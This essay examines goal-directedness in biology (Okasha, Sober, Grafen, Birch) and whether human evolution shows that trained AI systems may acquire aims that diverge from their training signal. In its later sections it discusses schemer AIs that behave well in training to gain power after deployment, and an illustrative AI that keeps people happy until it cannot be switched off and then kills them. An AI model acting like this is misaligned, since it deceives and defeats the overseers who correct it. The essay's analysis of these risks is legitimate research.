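A target and a criterion can differ even for one simple behavior. Some freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright pointed out that experimenters can use artificial lights to find the target of this movement, which is a roughly constant brightness around the plankton. But the behavior probably spread for a different reason. Okasha suggests that it helped plankton avoid predators, with brightness serving as a cue. Selection on one thing can therefore produce a creature that pursues another, even when the creature hardly has a mind.

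### A person, a thermostat, a ball and a sieve

Four simple cases show how the senses differ.

| | Wanted goal | Target | As-if goal | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person fetching water | Yes | Usually | Useful | Only when choosing among things |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Adds little | No |
| Ball in a bowl | No | Disputed | Adds little | No |
| Sieve | No | No, if feedback is necessary | Adds nothing | Yes |

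A thermostat has a target but does not sort anything, so a system can meet a demanding test and fail an easier one.

People are the clearest case of a wanted goal, but they often do badly on persistence and plasticity because they get distracted, change their minds or give up. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills, even though the patient wants the drink the whole time. Okasha concludes that we call human actions goal-directed because of the representation behind them, not because they follow the same pattern as processes like the regulation of body temperature.

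A thermostat set to 20 degrees warms a room to that temperature from 10 degrees or from 15, and runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window. It is less clear whether the thermostat represents its target. It compares a setting with a reading, and Okasha says that some goal-directed animal behavior works by this kind of comparison. Tugby finds it hard to see how such simple systems could literally contain representations. Even if a thermostat does represent its target, very few people would say that it wants the room to be warm, so a system could represent an outcome without wanting it.

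The ball is a harder case because it seems to show both plasticity and persistence. It ends up at the bottom of the bowl wherever we release it on the side, and it rolls back if we nudge it away. Nagel did not want to call the ball goal-directed, so he added the condition that the behavior must be produced by an independent mechanism too complex to attribute to simple laws of nature. His example was the governor that controls an engine's speed. McShea objects that a governor obeys the laws of nature just as a ball does, and that there is no principled way to separate lawlike mechanisms from the rest. He accepts that the ball is goal-directed to a small degree.

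Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude the ball because they hold that only active behavior can be purposeful, and that an object behaves actively only if it supplies the energy itself. But they class a bird's soaring flight as passive, so a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose, which is hard to believe. None of these attempts to deal with the ball is entirely satisfactory. The problem matters for AI because people often picture gradient descent as a ball rolling downhill.

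A sieve can also look persistent and plastic. If someone shakes it for long enough, only large stones remain, whatever the original mixture was, and any sand added later falls through too. But the sieve has no feedback, because nothing about it changes in response to how much sand is left. The holes stay the same size, and the shaking need not get any harder. If having a target didn't require feedback or compensating changes, almost anything that settles into a stable state would have one.

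The senses also differ over what counts as a mistake. *Mistakes in Action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that goal-directed activities such as building a nest or learning a song have to be judged against a standard of correctness. A bird can therefore get its song wrong. But when a large stone slips through a tear in a sieve, that is a mistake only to the person who wanted the stone. So a bare criterion like the sieve's is not enough for the difficulty claim, which counts the human case as a failure.

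### Organisms as agents and "Mother Nature" as an agent

Biologists constantly use as-if goals, and in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) Okasha examines when this is justified. He distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating natural selection as one. A biologist who says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself is treating the organism as an agent, while someone who says that Mother Nature chooses the best variants and throws away the rest is treating selection as one.

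Organisms need not want the goals that biologists ascribe to them in this way. A biologist may explain why female rats kill malformed offspring by saying that they don't want to waste resources on young that won't survive. As Okasha points out, such explanations concern why the behavior evolved, not what goes on in the animal's head. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers as if they wanted the queen's offspring to be reared instead, although their nervous systems are too simple for any such desire. Similarly, a biologist could describe early humans as if they were trying to spread their genes, though they actually wanted food and sex. The two descriptions are compatible, but the argument about AI relies on the description of what people actually want.

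Okasha argues that an organism's "unity of purpose" justifies treating it as an agent. By this he means that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness. Most organisms come close enough because they have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their own genes. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke is an exception. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where it may be eaten by a sheep, which the fluke needs to get into to complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant did served the ant would misunderstand this behavior.

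Okasha thinks it is harder to justify treating selection as an agent. If Mother Nature were choosing in order to maximize fitness, we would expect fitness to rise reliably. He finds that the main theoretical attempts to show that selection maximizes fitness, including Fisher's theorem, depend on assumptions that do not always hold, as with the trees that shade one another. According to the philosopher Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the book concludes that theory gives no general justification for the claim. Biologists have to study organisms to establish how well adapted they are, and good adaptation does not show that the process that produced it had a goal.

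Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, although it can help people learn the subject. He says the practice has too often led people to think of selection as goal-directed, and notes that Darwin was uneasy about having described nature as something like an agent. The philosopher Hannah Rubin, however, has defended the practice.

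Wilson is less convinced by the requirement of unity. Human beings often have conflicting motives, and we still treat them as agents. If unity comes in degrees, it is unclear how much an organism needs to count as an agent, or when a biologist should stop talking about what the organism wants and talk about its genes instead.

Yudkowsky's "Evolution Fairy" and Soares's phrase about "optimizing apes" both treat selection as an agent, at least figuratively. By Okasha's standards, this is the less justified kind of as-if talk.

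### What genes "want"

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, defends the working method of treating genes as if they had emotions and desires. He accepts that genes have no emotions and cannot literally want anything, but he thinks this method has brought biologists great progress since the 1960s, including much of the modern theory of foraging, sexual selection and conflict between parents and offspring. He also applies to genes the economic idea of revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from what people choose. Genes have evolved machinery that corrects copying errors, so they behave as if they preferred not to mutate. They have also evolved defenses against cancer, so they behave as if they preferred long-term copying through offspring to the quick multiplication of cells inside one body.

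The biologist Andy Gardner (2019) makes a similar case for treating organisms as agents. He says that people are much better at solving logical problems when the problems are about agents with goals, so biologists who think this way are more likely to notice interesting patterns than if they only tracked how common each genotype was. Veit replies that a method can be popular among scientists without being useful. He adds that biologists often do a lot of empirical work to learn how selection shaped a beehive, and only then find it helpful to describe the hive as an agent.

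Gardner and Miller are surely right that as-if goals can help biologists think. Miller's version is weakest where he suggests that every adaptation reveals a preference of the genes. If we infer the preferences from whatever evolved, we can never be wrong about them, and they don't explain anything. If no defenses against cancer had evolved, we could have said that the genes preferred bodies that took less energy to build.

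### When an as-if goal is more than a figure of speech

Ascribing an as-if goal to something is justified only if the goal predicts cases that nobody used to choose it, rules out some outcomes, and does better than other goals one might ascribe to the same thing. Okasha's example of a fruit fly illustrates these requirements.

In *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant X chromosome that stops them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. These males make far fewer sperm than other males, and all their offspring are daughters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary male has 20 offspring and passes his X chromosome to his 10 daughters. A male with the variant has 14 offspring, but all 14 receive his X.

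| | Ordinary male | Male with the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring | 20 | 14 |
| Copies of his X chromosome passed on | 10 | 14 |
| Average copies passed on of a gene he carries once on an ordinary chromosome | 10 | 7 |

We would expect this trait to spread if we treat the X chromosome as an agent that wants copies of itself, but not if we treat the fly as an agent that wants as many offspring as possible. The trait's existence favors treating the chromosome as the agent. Doing so also suggests looking for variants on the other chromosomes that restore normal sperm, which would tend to spread because genes on those chromosomes lose out. Okasha makes the same point about an imaginary mouse gene that causes mothers to kill pups that lack a copy of it. Selection would favor genes elsewhere that suppressed it.

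An as-if goal also has to improve on plain descriptions that mention no goal. The ball in the bowl doesn't always act as if it wants to reach the lowest point, because it may come to rest in a deep enough dent in the side. We could say instead that it only wants to go downhill from wherever it is. That fits the dent, but it adds nothing to what we already know about how balls roll.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't favor one goal over another. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes with red doors, for example, we can predict the network's path equally well by supposing that its goal is to reach doors or that its goal is to reach red things.

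## How a mind can diverge from what selected it when nothing had a goal

Suppose that natural selection has no more of a goal than a sieve does. It has a criterion, leaving more copies than rivals, and nothing else. Someone who accepts this can still make an argument about AI:

1. A process keeps or strengthens some variants and not others, according to a criterion.
2. Some of those variants are minds that pursue things. The process responds to what they do, so it can keep a mind with any aim that leads to conduct scoring well on the criterion.
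3. In new conditions, the same aim can lead to conduct that scores badly.
4. So a process can produce a mind that later acts in ways that would never have got it selected.

Divergence occurs in the last step, when an acquired aim leads to behavior that scores poorly on the criterion that produced the aim. None of the steps involves attributing a goal to the process.

Even peralice, a hostile critic, accepts this point in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*. A commenter on that essay makes the argument without relying on evolution. If all we know about a complicated system is that someone adjusted it until its loss was low, we don't know how it achieves the low loss, so we can't predict with much confidence what it will do outside training. On this view, human evolution is evidence for the argument, not the argument itself.

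### Sweetness-seekers and calorie-reckoners

In a hypothetical species, each animal reproduces alone and its offspring resemble it. Some animals, the sweetness-seekers, eat whatever tastes sweetest. Others, the calorie-reckoners, work out how much energy each food contains and eat the richest. For a long time the only sweet food is ripe fruit, which is nourishing, so both kinds eat equally well. But reckoning takes a larger brain and more time, so each reckoner has one fewer offspring. Calorie-free sweeteners appear much later.

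| Offspring per animal | Sweet food is nourishing | Calorie-free sweeteners are everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness-seekers | 10 | 2 |
| Calorie-reckoners | 9 | 9 |

If the two kinds start out equally common, sweetness-seekers make up about 89% of the population after 20 generations and more than 99% after 50. When the sweeteners arrive, these animals still want sweetness and get more of it than any of their ancestors did, but they leave 2 offspring each, when a different aim would have allowed 9. Selection now favors the reckoners, which outnumber them after four generations, but until then most of the population has an aim that serves the criterion very badly.

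The example consists of two kinds of animal, two environments and four numbers. It doesn't assume that anything wanted the animals to count calories, and adding that assumption would not change the numbers.

If reckoning didn't reduce the number of offspring, both kinds would leave 10 and chance would decide between them, much as training cannot distinguish between seeking doors and seeking red things when every door is red. Because reckoning does reduce that number, selection favors the aim that later goes wrong.

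The outcome also depends on how reliably sweetness indicated calories. Suppose that one animal in eight had always grown up among sweet but worthless plants, where seekers left 2 offspring and reckoners left 9. Seekers would then have averaged 7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 2 = 9, the same as reckoners. If more than one in eight had grown up among such plants, reckoners would have spread and the sweeteners would have done no harm. So a process without a goal can also produce a mind that copes well with new conditions. The divergence occurs because the old conditions seldom separated sweetness from calories, not because the process lacked a goal.

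Yudkowsky explains the human taste for sugar in the same way. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, he treats "Evolution did it" as shorthand for a long history of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and reproduced.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) say in *The Past Explains the Present* that present conditions play no part in explaining how an animal is built, because selection built it in the past. Its behavior still serves its fitness only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the ways that matter. They say biologists can express this theory entirely in terms of causes, and they warn against talk of evolution's "goal". Feedback in evolution looks a little like goal-seeking in animals, so people go from saying that evolution maximizes fitness to saying that organisms try to. Tooby and Cosmides were worried about biologists who expected too little divergence, whereas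 Sotala worries that talk of goals makes people expect too much.

Fruit flies provide a rough real-life counterpart to the invented animals. In *Erythritol, a Non-Nutritive Sugar Alcohol Sweetener and the Main Component of Truvia®* (2014), Baudier, Kaschock-Marenda and colleagues added various sweeteners to flies' food. Flies that got Truvia lived for 5.8 days on average, compared with 39 to 51 days for flies on the other foods. The researchers traced the harm to erythritol, which has no nutritional value for the flies. Flies that could choose freely between erythritol and ordinary sugar still ate some erythritol, and when the two were at equal concentrations, the flies died after about two weeks. *Comparative Transcriptomic Analysis Revealing the Potential Mechanisms of Erythritol-Caused Mortality and Oviposition* adds that erythritol sharply reduces the number of eggs females lay, so eating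 it harms the flies' reproduction as well as their survival.

The parallel is imperfect, because erythritol is toxic to flies. The other artificial sweeteners had no significant effect on lifespan compared with sugar, and all the food contained cornmeal and yeast, so the flies were not starving. A fly may also have too simple a mind to pursue anything in the sense that people do. But such cases are common enough that biologists have a name for them, "ecological traps". *The evolution of personality disorders*, a 2023 review, describes these as situations in which animals rely on cues that used to raise their fitness and now lower it. Some seabirds choose floating plastic over fish, and some insects lay their eggs on asphalt instead of ponds.

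### Marbles and firms

A sieve also has a criterion, but nobody would worry about what comes out of one. The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's sorting toy to explain how selection works. His paper *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, in which someone pours marbles through a filter with round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red, and all the square ones are some other color. The filter sorts the marbles by shape, even though only red ones get through.

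In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* red marbles but selection *for* roundness. There is selection of a trait whenever individuals with it do better on average, but selection for it only when having the trait causes them to do better. Fodor argued that selection for a trait would require either an agent who chooses, such as Mother Nature, or general laws about which traits are fitter, and that neither exists. Sober answers that causal facts are enough. The filter sorts for shape because of how it works, and biologists can likewise find out that farm pests underwent selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT. A process can therefore have a definite criterion even when no one is choosing.

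The marbles still cannot diverge. If a wax marble gets through the filter and then softens in the sun until it is too flat to get through again, it no longer meets the criterion that selected it, but it isn't pursuing anything. In the invented species, the sweetness of fruit corresponds to the redness of the marbles, because it only accompanied the calories that nourished the animals. Unlike a marble, which can do nothing about its color, an animal can look for sweetness, and it may keep looking when sweetness no longer comes with calories.

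Firms can diverge from what selected them because the people in them have their own goals. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a market selects firms by the profits they actually make. Profitable firms survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do and whether or not they knew the criterion. A firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

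Alchian imagines thousands of travelers who leave Chicago by roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one it is can predict where travelers will still be driving the next day, without knowing anything about their plans. If the gas stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveler has changed course.

A baker might care about making the best bread in town and hardly look at the accounts. As long as customers will pay for good bread, her bakery makes a profit and outlasts its rivals. Then a supermarket opens nearby and sells cheap loaves. She keeps baking as before, and the bakery loses money. Her aim has diverged from the criterion that kept her in business, even though the market never had a goal.

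The baker is in one respect a weaker case than the sweetness-seekers, because the market kept her business going but did not give her the love of bread, whereas natural selection builds up an animal's drives over many generations. Her success might also have been unrelated to her aim. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. A firm's long survival is therefore poor evidence that its owner's motives helped it survive.

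### Different aims behind the same training score

This description also fits AI training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a trained system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. For example, a pattern that makes a robot reach for nearby trash gains influence if the robot is rewarded for picking up trash.

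The essay applies this to a system that writes code. Its reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from a second AI model that judges the work. Systems with very different aims could earn the maximum reward. One might want reward itself. Another might be what the essay calls a schemer, which wants something in the distant future, such as a large number of paperclips, and behaves well in training because it expects to have more power after deployment. A third might have a mix of narrower aims, such as passing whatever tests it is given and pleasing the judge.

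A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that these systems could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. It compares them to people, who differ in how much they want status, risk, novelty or children. Selection favored each of these motives in some of our ancestors, and today they lead people into very different lives. The essay also says that the model leaves out the effects of a system reflecting on its own aims, which might be the main influence on those aims.

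Neither essay treats training as having a goal, and both are cautious about attributing motives to the trained systems. The first essay uses motives to predict behavior and doesn't claim that anything inside the network is shaped like one. It may therefore be enough for the argument that the trained system acts as if it had a goal, as long as that goal correctly predicts what the system does in new conditions. Good behavior in training can't confirm that it does, because all the candidate goals predict that behavior.

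### What "defection" could mean

Yudkowsky's statement that humans "broke alignment" with natural selection could mean several things. The mildest is that people's aims differ from the criterion that selected them. This difference requires only a criterion and an aim, and it can exist without bad consequences. The sweetness-seekers' aim differed from the criterion even when they were leaving 10 offspring each.

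A difference of this kind is not alarming in itself. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of hunger. Selection made people care a great deal about food, but hunger is now fairly cheap to satisfy. Similarly, an AI with a minor unintended preference need not be dangerous, but it becomes dangerous if the best way to satisfy that preference is to get around its developers' control.

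Saying that humans *failed* makes the further claim that they fell short of a standard they ought to have met. Natural selection doesn't supply such a standard. We can rank people by how many copies of their genes they leave, just as we can rank them by height, but short people have not failed at anything. Yudkowsky himself notes that a screwdriver's purpose is in its designer's mind, not in the screwdriver. Humans had no designer whose mind could contain a purpose for them.

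AI systems have developers, whose intentions provide a standard that evolution lacked. But what developers want is not the same as the loss or reward they train with. In the behavioral selection model, if a system can earn more reward by disobeying instructions than by following them, training works against the motive developers intended. Such a system could score perfectly and still fail to do what its developers want. AI training can therefore go wrong in two ways. The loss may not capture what developers want, and the system may acquire an aim that departs from the loss. Human evolution illustrates only the second, because there was no designer whose intentions reproductive success could fail to capture.

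Betrayal also requires that someone has interests at stake and relies on the other party, and that the other party can understand this. A couple who use contraception depart from the criterion of selection without betraying anybody. Likewise, a manager who spends a company's money on a grand office may betray the shareholders, but not the market. Developers and users of AI do have interests and rely on the system, so whether it can betray them depends on what kind of system it is. The network that goes to a red object instead of a door fails them without betraying them. A schemer that behaves well so that people will deploy it comes much closer to betrayal.

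A commenter on peralice's essay argues that none of this matters, since gradient descent has no goals either. The commenter compares the people who start a training run to a hypothetical alien who seeded Earth with the first self-copying molecule, and says that what either of them wanted is irrelevant. The commenter is right that a maker's wishes don't affect whether an aim diverges from the criterion, but without those wishes there is no one by whose standard the result could be a failure. If an alien had started the invented species hoping for calorie-reckoners, the animals would leave exactly as many offspring as before, but the alien would have a reason to be disappointed. "Broke alignment" therefore describes what might happen with AI better than it describes what happened with us.

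### Soares's reply

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares briefly considers the objection that nobody can say whether selection "wanted" people to have many descendants or many copies of their genome. He agrees that the question is nonsense, because "evolution is not really the sort of entity that can want", but he thinks this doesn't improve the situation. We wouldn't particularly care even if evolution could somehow tell us to stick to the genes, and it isn't coherent enough to do that. He expects that an AI system would by default regard humans in the same way. It might notice that people would dislike its plans under some interpretations of what they want, and conclude that humans are "not really coherent enough to be seen as having clear goals".

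Soares's thought experiment of a shouting evolution partly answers the objection that human conduct is uninformative because nobody told our ancestors to pursue fitness. It suggests that being told would make little difference to creatures that already care about other things. People who learn in a biology class what selection favored do not usually plan their lives around it. Knowing what its maker wanted changes a mind's conduct only if the mind cares about that.

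The objection is that the human case can't be evidence that trying to instil something tends to fail, because selection wasn't trying to instil anything. The part of Soares's reply about how AI systems would regard humans doesn't address this. It describes what an AI system would do if it already didn't care about people. That description may be accurate, but it assumes the outcome that the human case was supposed to show is likely. A system that did care about people would have a good reason to ask them what they meant when their wishes were unclear.

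The comparison between humans and evolution is also strained. People contradict themselves and each other, and nobody could write down everything they want. But unlike evolution, they can object, explain, switch a system off and train it again, and nearly all of them would say they don't want to be killed. Soares's reply therefore supports the claim that a maker's lack of coherent wishes won't protect it from a mind with other aims, but leaves open how likely such a mind is.

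### Drives that prescribe no particular action

Sotala argued that evolution never gave people a single explicit goal, which he thought undermined the stronger version of the argument. In the discussion under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, his main critic replied that all that matters is whether the resulting mind has sufficiently abstract drives, regardless of whether training has one explicit goal, several, or one that keeps changing.

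The critic describes a spectrum. At one end are behaviors like blinking, which are hard to separate from their goals. One might as well say that a cup has the goal of holding water. At the other end are the drives that the critic credited with eradicating smallpox, which specify almost nothing about how to satisfy them. Curiosity might once have led someone to try every plant to find out which were edible, and it now leads people to read books, launch rockets and do abstract mathematics.

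The sweetness-seekers in the earlier example simply encountered sweeteners. An animal that licks whatever tastes sweet will be in trouble only if someone else brings it a sweetener, but one that can plan how to get sweetness may invent a sweetener itself. People made both sucralose and contraceptives, so their drives helped create the new conditions in which those drives serve fitness poorly. A capable AI system might also create the conditions in which its aims diverge from its developers' wishes.

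The critic gives a deliberately strange example of this, in which an AI system wants to make tiny metal squiggles. While people can switch it off, it makes them happy, because that keeps it running. When they can no longer switch it off, it kills them and makes squiggles. The wish for squiggles explained its good behavior from the beginning, so the change required no new drive.

Sotala suspected a bait-and-switch. Early humans weren't intelligent enough to pursue fitness as their one explicit goal, but developers could train an AI system towards one explicit goal from the outset, so he questioned why a limitation of early humans should count against AI. In terms of the invented species, he is saying that reckoning might be no burden to an AI system. That would remove the sweetness-seekers' advantage, but the reckoners would gain one only if training included enough cases in which the two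 aims led to different scores.

A better reason for caution comes from the critic, who guessed in 2023 that even AlphaGo had no abstract drive to win and relied instead on many habits for particular situations, and that the language models of the time also lacked sufficiently abstract drives. If so, the reply describes a kind of mind that training had not yet produced. *The behavioral selection model* gives a reason to expect such drives to develop. When a system meets many new kinds of task, a general aim can guide it where it has no ready-made habit, so training strengthens the general aim more often. But it also describes as plausible that training will involve only a few kinds of reward, in which case a collection of narrow aims could do just as well. We can't tell from human curiosity which of these will happen.

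### The shared word "optimization"

Some critics accept every step of the restated argument and still deny that human evolution bears on AI. They say that calling both natural selection and gradient descent "optimization" doesn't show that they work in the same way. A lesson from one applies to the other only if the causes behind it are present in both. Without that requirement, people can choose whichever category gives them the forecast they want.

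peralice's point that selection shapes genomes and not finished brains is a concrete version of this worry. Genes would have to specify an animal that reliably grows up to want something very abstract, whatever environment it grows up in. peralice thinks this is plainly impossible, so selection's failure to do it is very weak evidence that training will fail. At most, the human case suggests that developers would fail if they could choose only a network's architecture and its hyperparameters (settings such as the step size), and nobody is trying to build a well-behaved AI system that way.

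Defenders can reply that they use evolution to draw attention to certain features of training, which people can then think about directly, and that they never meant to reason from a shared label. An answer to the LessWrong question *natural selection vs gradient descent* argues along these lines that if evolution brings too many unwanted associations, other examples could show how a system can fail to adopt its reward as a goal.

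This reply is reasonable, and we can use the restated argument to identify which features matter. The process has to respond to behavior, more than one aim has to lead to behavior that scores well, and the resulting mind has to act in conditions where those aims lead to different behavior. The bakery has these features even though a market has neither genes nor gradients. The claim that divergence can happen requires no other shared causal structure.

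The critics have a much stronger case when someone uses evolution to predict how often divergence will happen or how far it will go. In the invented species, sweetness-seekers won because reckoning meant having one fewer offspring, and a different reduction would have produced a different winner. *The behavioral selection model* lists several influences that could play a similar part in AI training. Systems first learn to imitate human writing, which may make the intended motives easy to acquire. Training may favor aims that take fewer parameters to represent or less computation to act on. There may also be far more aims that would make a system a schemer than aims that would make it seek reward. These influences push in different directions, and measuring them requires experiments on neural networks.

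## Which goal to ascribe to selection, and whether humans depart from it

How far humans have departed from the criterion that produced them depends on what that criterion measures. People who describe natural selection as if it had a goal have described that goal in several ways, and the phrase "leaving more copies than rivals" doesn't settle which one is meant. Humans are an enormous success by some of these descriptions and a failure by others.

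### Humans as a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell accepts human evolution as a test case but reaches the opposite conclusion to Soares. He takes selection's goal to be something like the number of copies of a species' genes. He estimates that humans score more than 10,000 on this measure if a typical great ape species scores 1. If an AI system served its developers as well as human brains have spread human genes, he thinks the future would be as good as anyone has hoped for.

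Soares pointed out that people invented condoms and never began to reason about their own fitness. Cannell replies that this criticizes a detail of the design when "all that matters is the score". He thinks selection did better by giving people many overlapping drives, so that when some fail in one person or period, others still work.

Cannell counts only extinction as failure. A species might become so intelligent that its members stopped reproducing and it died out. If this happened often, he argues, we would expect to find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or by early relatives of the elephant. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence against this because, as a commenter on the post points out, it could also mean that intelligence of this kind hardly ever evolves. Cannell also notes that we wouldn't be here to ask the question if our ancestors had died out in this way.

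In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue with the pseudonymous user TekhneMakre, Cannell explains why he measures success by the species rather than the individual. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection can't work unless some do better than others. He argues that a population can serve a goal perfectly even when nearly every member pursues something unrelated, because the differences average out. He expects the same to hold in a world with many AI systems. He admits that the comparison would no longer hold if the first very capable system took over alone. He likens that case to a single medieval person taking over the world by magic, and puts the chance that the result would still be reasonably good for human genes at 50% to 90%.

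Averaging over a population cancels out individual departures from a goal only when they go in different directions. The hypothetical sweetness-seekers all wanted sweetness, so they all went wrong in the same way when sweeteners arrived. Copies of one AI system would likewise share any aim it acquired in training.

### A gene that spreads while its species dies out

TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection favors genes for increasing their share of the gene pool, not for being numerous. The two are easy to confuse because a gene that makes more copies of itself usually gains a larger share as well. TekhneMakre separates them with two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but every copy makes all members, including carriers, reproduce slightly less. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than the others, but every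 copy makes all members reproduce slightly more.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every animal carries one of two versions of a gene, A or B, and reproduces alone. Carriers of A always leave 0.1 more offspring than carriers of B. But a carrier of A leaves 0.3 fewer offspring when everyone else carries A than when everyone else carries B.

| Share of animals carrying A | Offspring per carrier of A | Offspring per carrier of B | Average |
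|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Almost all | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Carriers of A do better in every row, so A keeps spreading. If a population starts with 1,000 animals, 100 of them carrying A, it grows to about 3,060 over 24 generations, by which time just over half carry A. It then shrinks, and after 47 generations it is below 1,000 again, with 93% carrying A. It goes on shrinking by about a tenth each generation until no animals are left. If all 1,000 had carried B, the population would have grown to about 88,000 after 47 generations.

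Treating selection as if it worked towards a larger share would have led us to predict correctly that A would spread, whereas treating it as if it worked towards the largest number of copies would have led us to expect B to spread.

TekhneMakre adds that selection comes closer to favoring sheer numbers while a species still has room to grow. This doesn't happen in the table, because carriers of A outbreed carriers of B whether the population is growing or shrinking. The result does depend on the harm falling on everyone equally. If the animals lived in separate groups and A harmed only its carriers' own group, groups full of B carriers could outgrow the rest.

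Cannell replied, roughly, that a gene like A may fail in the long run by being too successful, and that organisms have evolved many defenses against DNA that copies itself at the body's expense. Cannell also argued that selection acts on species, since they too multiply or die out. TekhneMakre answered that the overwhelming majority of the selection that shaped us was between variants within a gene pool. That seems right, because every generation brings a great many births and deaths for selection to act on, whereas a species can die out only once. The defenses don't require selection between species either, because other genes in the same body gain by suppressing selfish DNA, as they do with the X chromosome variant in Okasha's fruit flies.

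Another commenter on Cannell's post finds the idea of a rising share absurd for a different reason. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten, but that all ten survivors carried, would get a perfect score, even though most people would call that an evolutionary disaster. But selection can produce this outcome if the gene gives its carriers an advantage over their neighbors, so a description that allows for it is more accurate than one that rules it out.

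TekhneMakre also suspects Cannell of choosing the goal after seeing the result. If we define a search's goal as whatever striking thing it happened to produce, no search can ever fail.

### What biologists think selection maximizes

Many biologists say that selection maximizes fitness, but this doesn't settle which goal to ascribe to it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four things they could mean. "Fitness" could be a population's average fitness or how well each organism does for itself. In either case, they could mean that evolution reaches equilibrium only where this quantity is highest, or merely that selection reliably increases it.

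Average fitness rises in simple models, in which a single gene matters, mating is random and the fitness of each genotype stays the same. But Birch describes a 1964 model by P. A. P. Moran in which two genes matter and the fitness of every combination stays fixed, yet average fitness can fall because parents with a good combination don't always pass it on intact.

Average fitness can also fall when success depends on what others are doing, as with the trees that shade one another. The biologist Alan Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, works through the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource. Doves share it peacefully, while Hawks fight for it and may get hurt. With his numbers, each animal in a population of Doves leaves 6.25 offspring. A single Hawk among them would leave 7.5, so Hawks spread until they make up half of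 the population, and by then everyone leaves about 5.6. (Grafen then holds the size of the population constant, which rescales these figures but doesn't change which behavior spreads.)

Fisher's fundamental theorem is compatible with these cases because, on the reading that George Price proposed in 1972, it covers only part of the change in average fitness:

$$\Delta_F \bar{W} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar{W}}$$

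Here $\bar{W}$ is average fitness and $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive genetic variance in fitness. The left-hand side is the change that would occur if every gene kept its current average effect on fitness. In the invented population, when half the animals carry A, carriers leave 1.05 offspring and the others leave 0.95, so the average is 1 and the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. The theorem therefore gives an increase of 0.0025. In the next generation 52.5% of the animals carry A, and if the two kinds still left 1.05 and 0.95 offspring, the average would be 1.0025. But the additional copies of A reduce the number of offspring each animal leaves by 0.0075. The two kinds now leave 1.0425 and 0.9425 offspring, and the average is 0.995. The total change is a fall of 0.005, which is the theorem's gain of 0.0025 minus the loss of 0.0075.

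Birch thinks the gain alone doesn't measure the effect of natural selection, because selection also caused the loss by spreading A. Grafen disagrees. Selection has no foresight, so he argues that we should measure its effect by the circumstances of the moment and treat the later harm as a change in the conditions under which selection then acts. He regards the theorem as proof that selection is an improving process.

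Even if Grafen is right, the improvements need not add up to overall progress. He accepts that the standard of good design keeps shifting, and says biologists should welcome this as a fact about their subject. He also distinguishes improving fitness from maximizing it, and in this paper defends only the claim that selection improves it.

When ecologists talk of maximizing, they usually mean that an individual animal will act as if it were trying to maximize its own inclusive fitness, given what the other animals are doing. This can be true even when the population's average fitness is as low as it can get. When every animal carries A, for example, each is fitter than it would be with B.

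Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project tries to put this assumption on a mathematical footing. It starts from a simplified form of the Price equation, which describes how the frequency $p$ of a gene changes:

$$\Delta \bar{p} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, p)}{\bar{w}}$$

The numerator measures how strongly carrying the gene is associated with having more offspring, $w$. Grafen then proves that if every organism already does the best it can, selection doesn't change gene frequencies and no feasible newcomer would have an advantage. He also proves the converse. The original proofs assume no mutation and that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common its traits are. He later extended them to social behavior by using inclusive fitness instead of an individual's own number of offspring.

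Birch accepts the proofs but doubts that they show what ecologists need. Suppose that animals with two different versions of a gene do best, and that every animal in a population has both. Nothing could improve on this population, yet it won't last, because half of the next generation will inherit two copies of the same version. (People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection from malaria, while people with two copies have a serious blood disease.) Birch also points out that the proofs hold even when variants replace each other in an endless cycle, as with the toxin-making bacteria, so they don't show that selection usually leads organisms towards the best available design.

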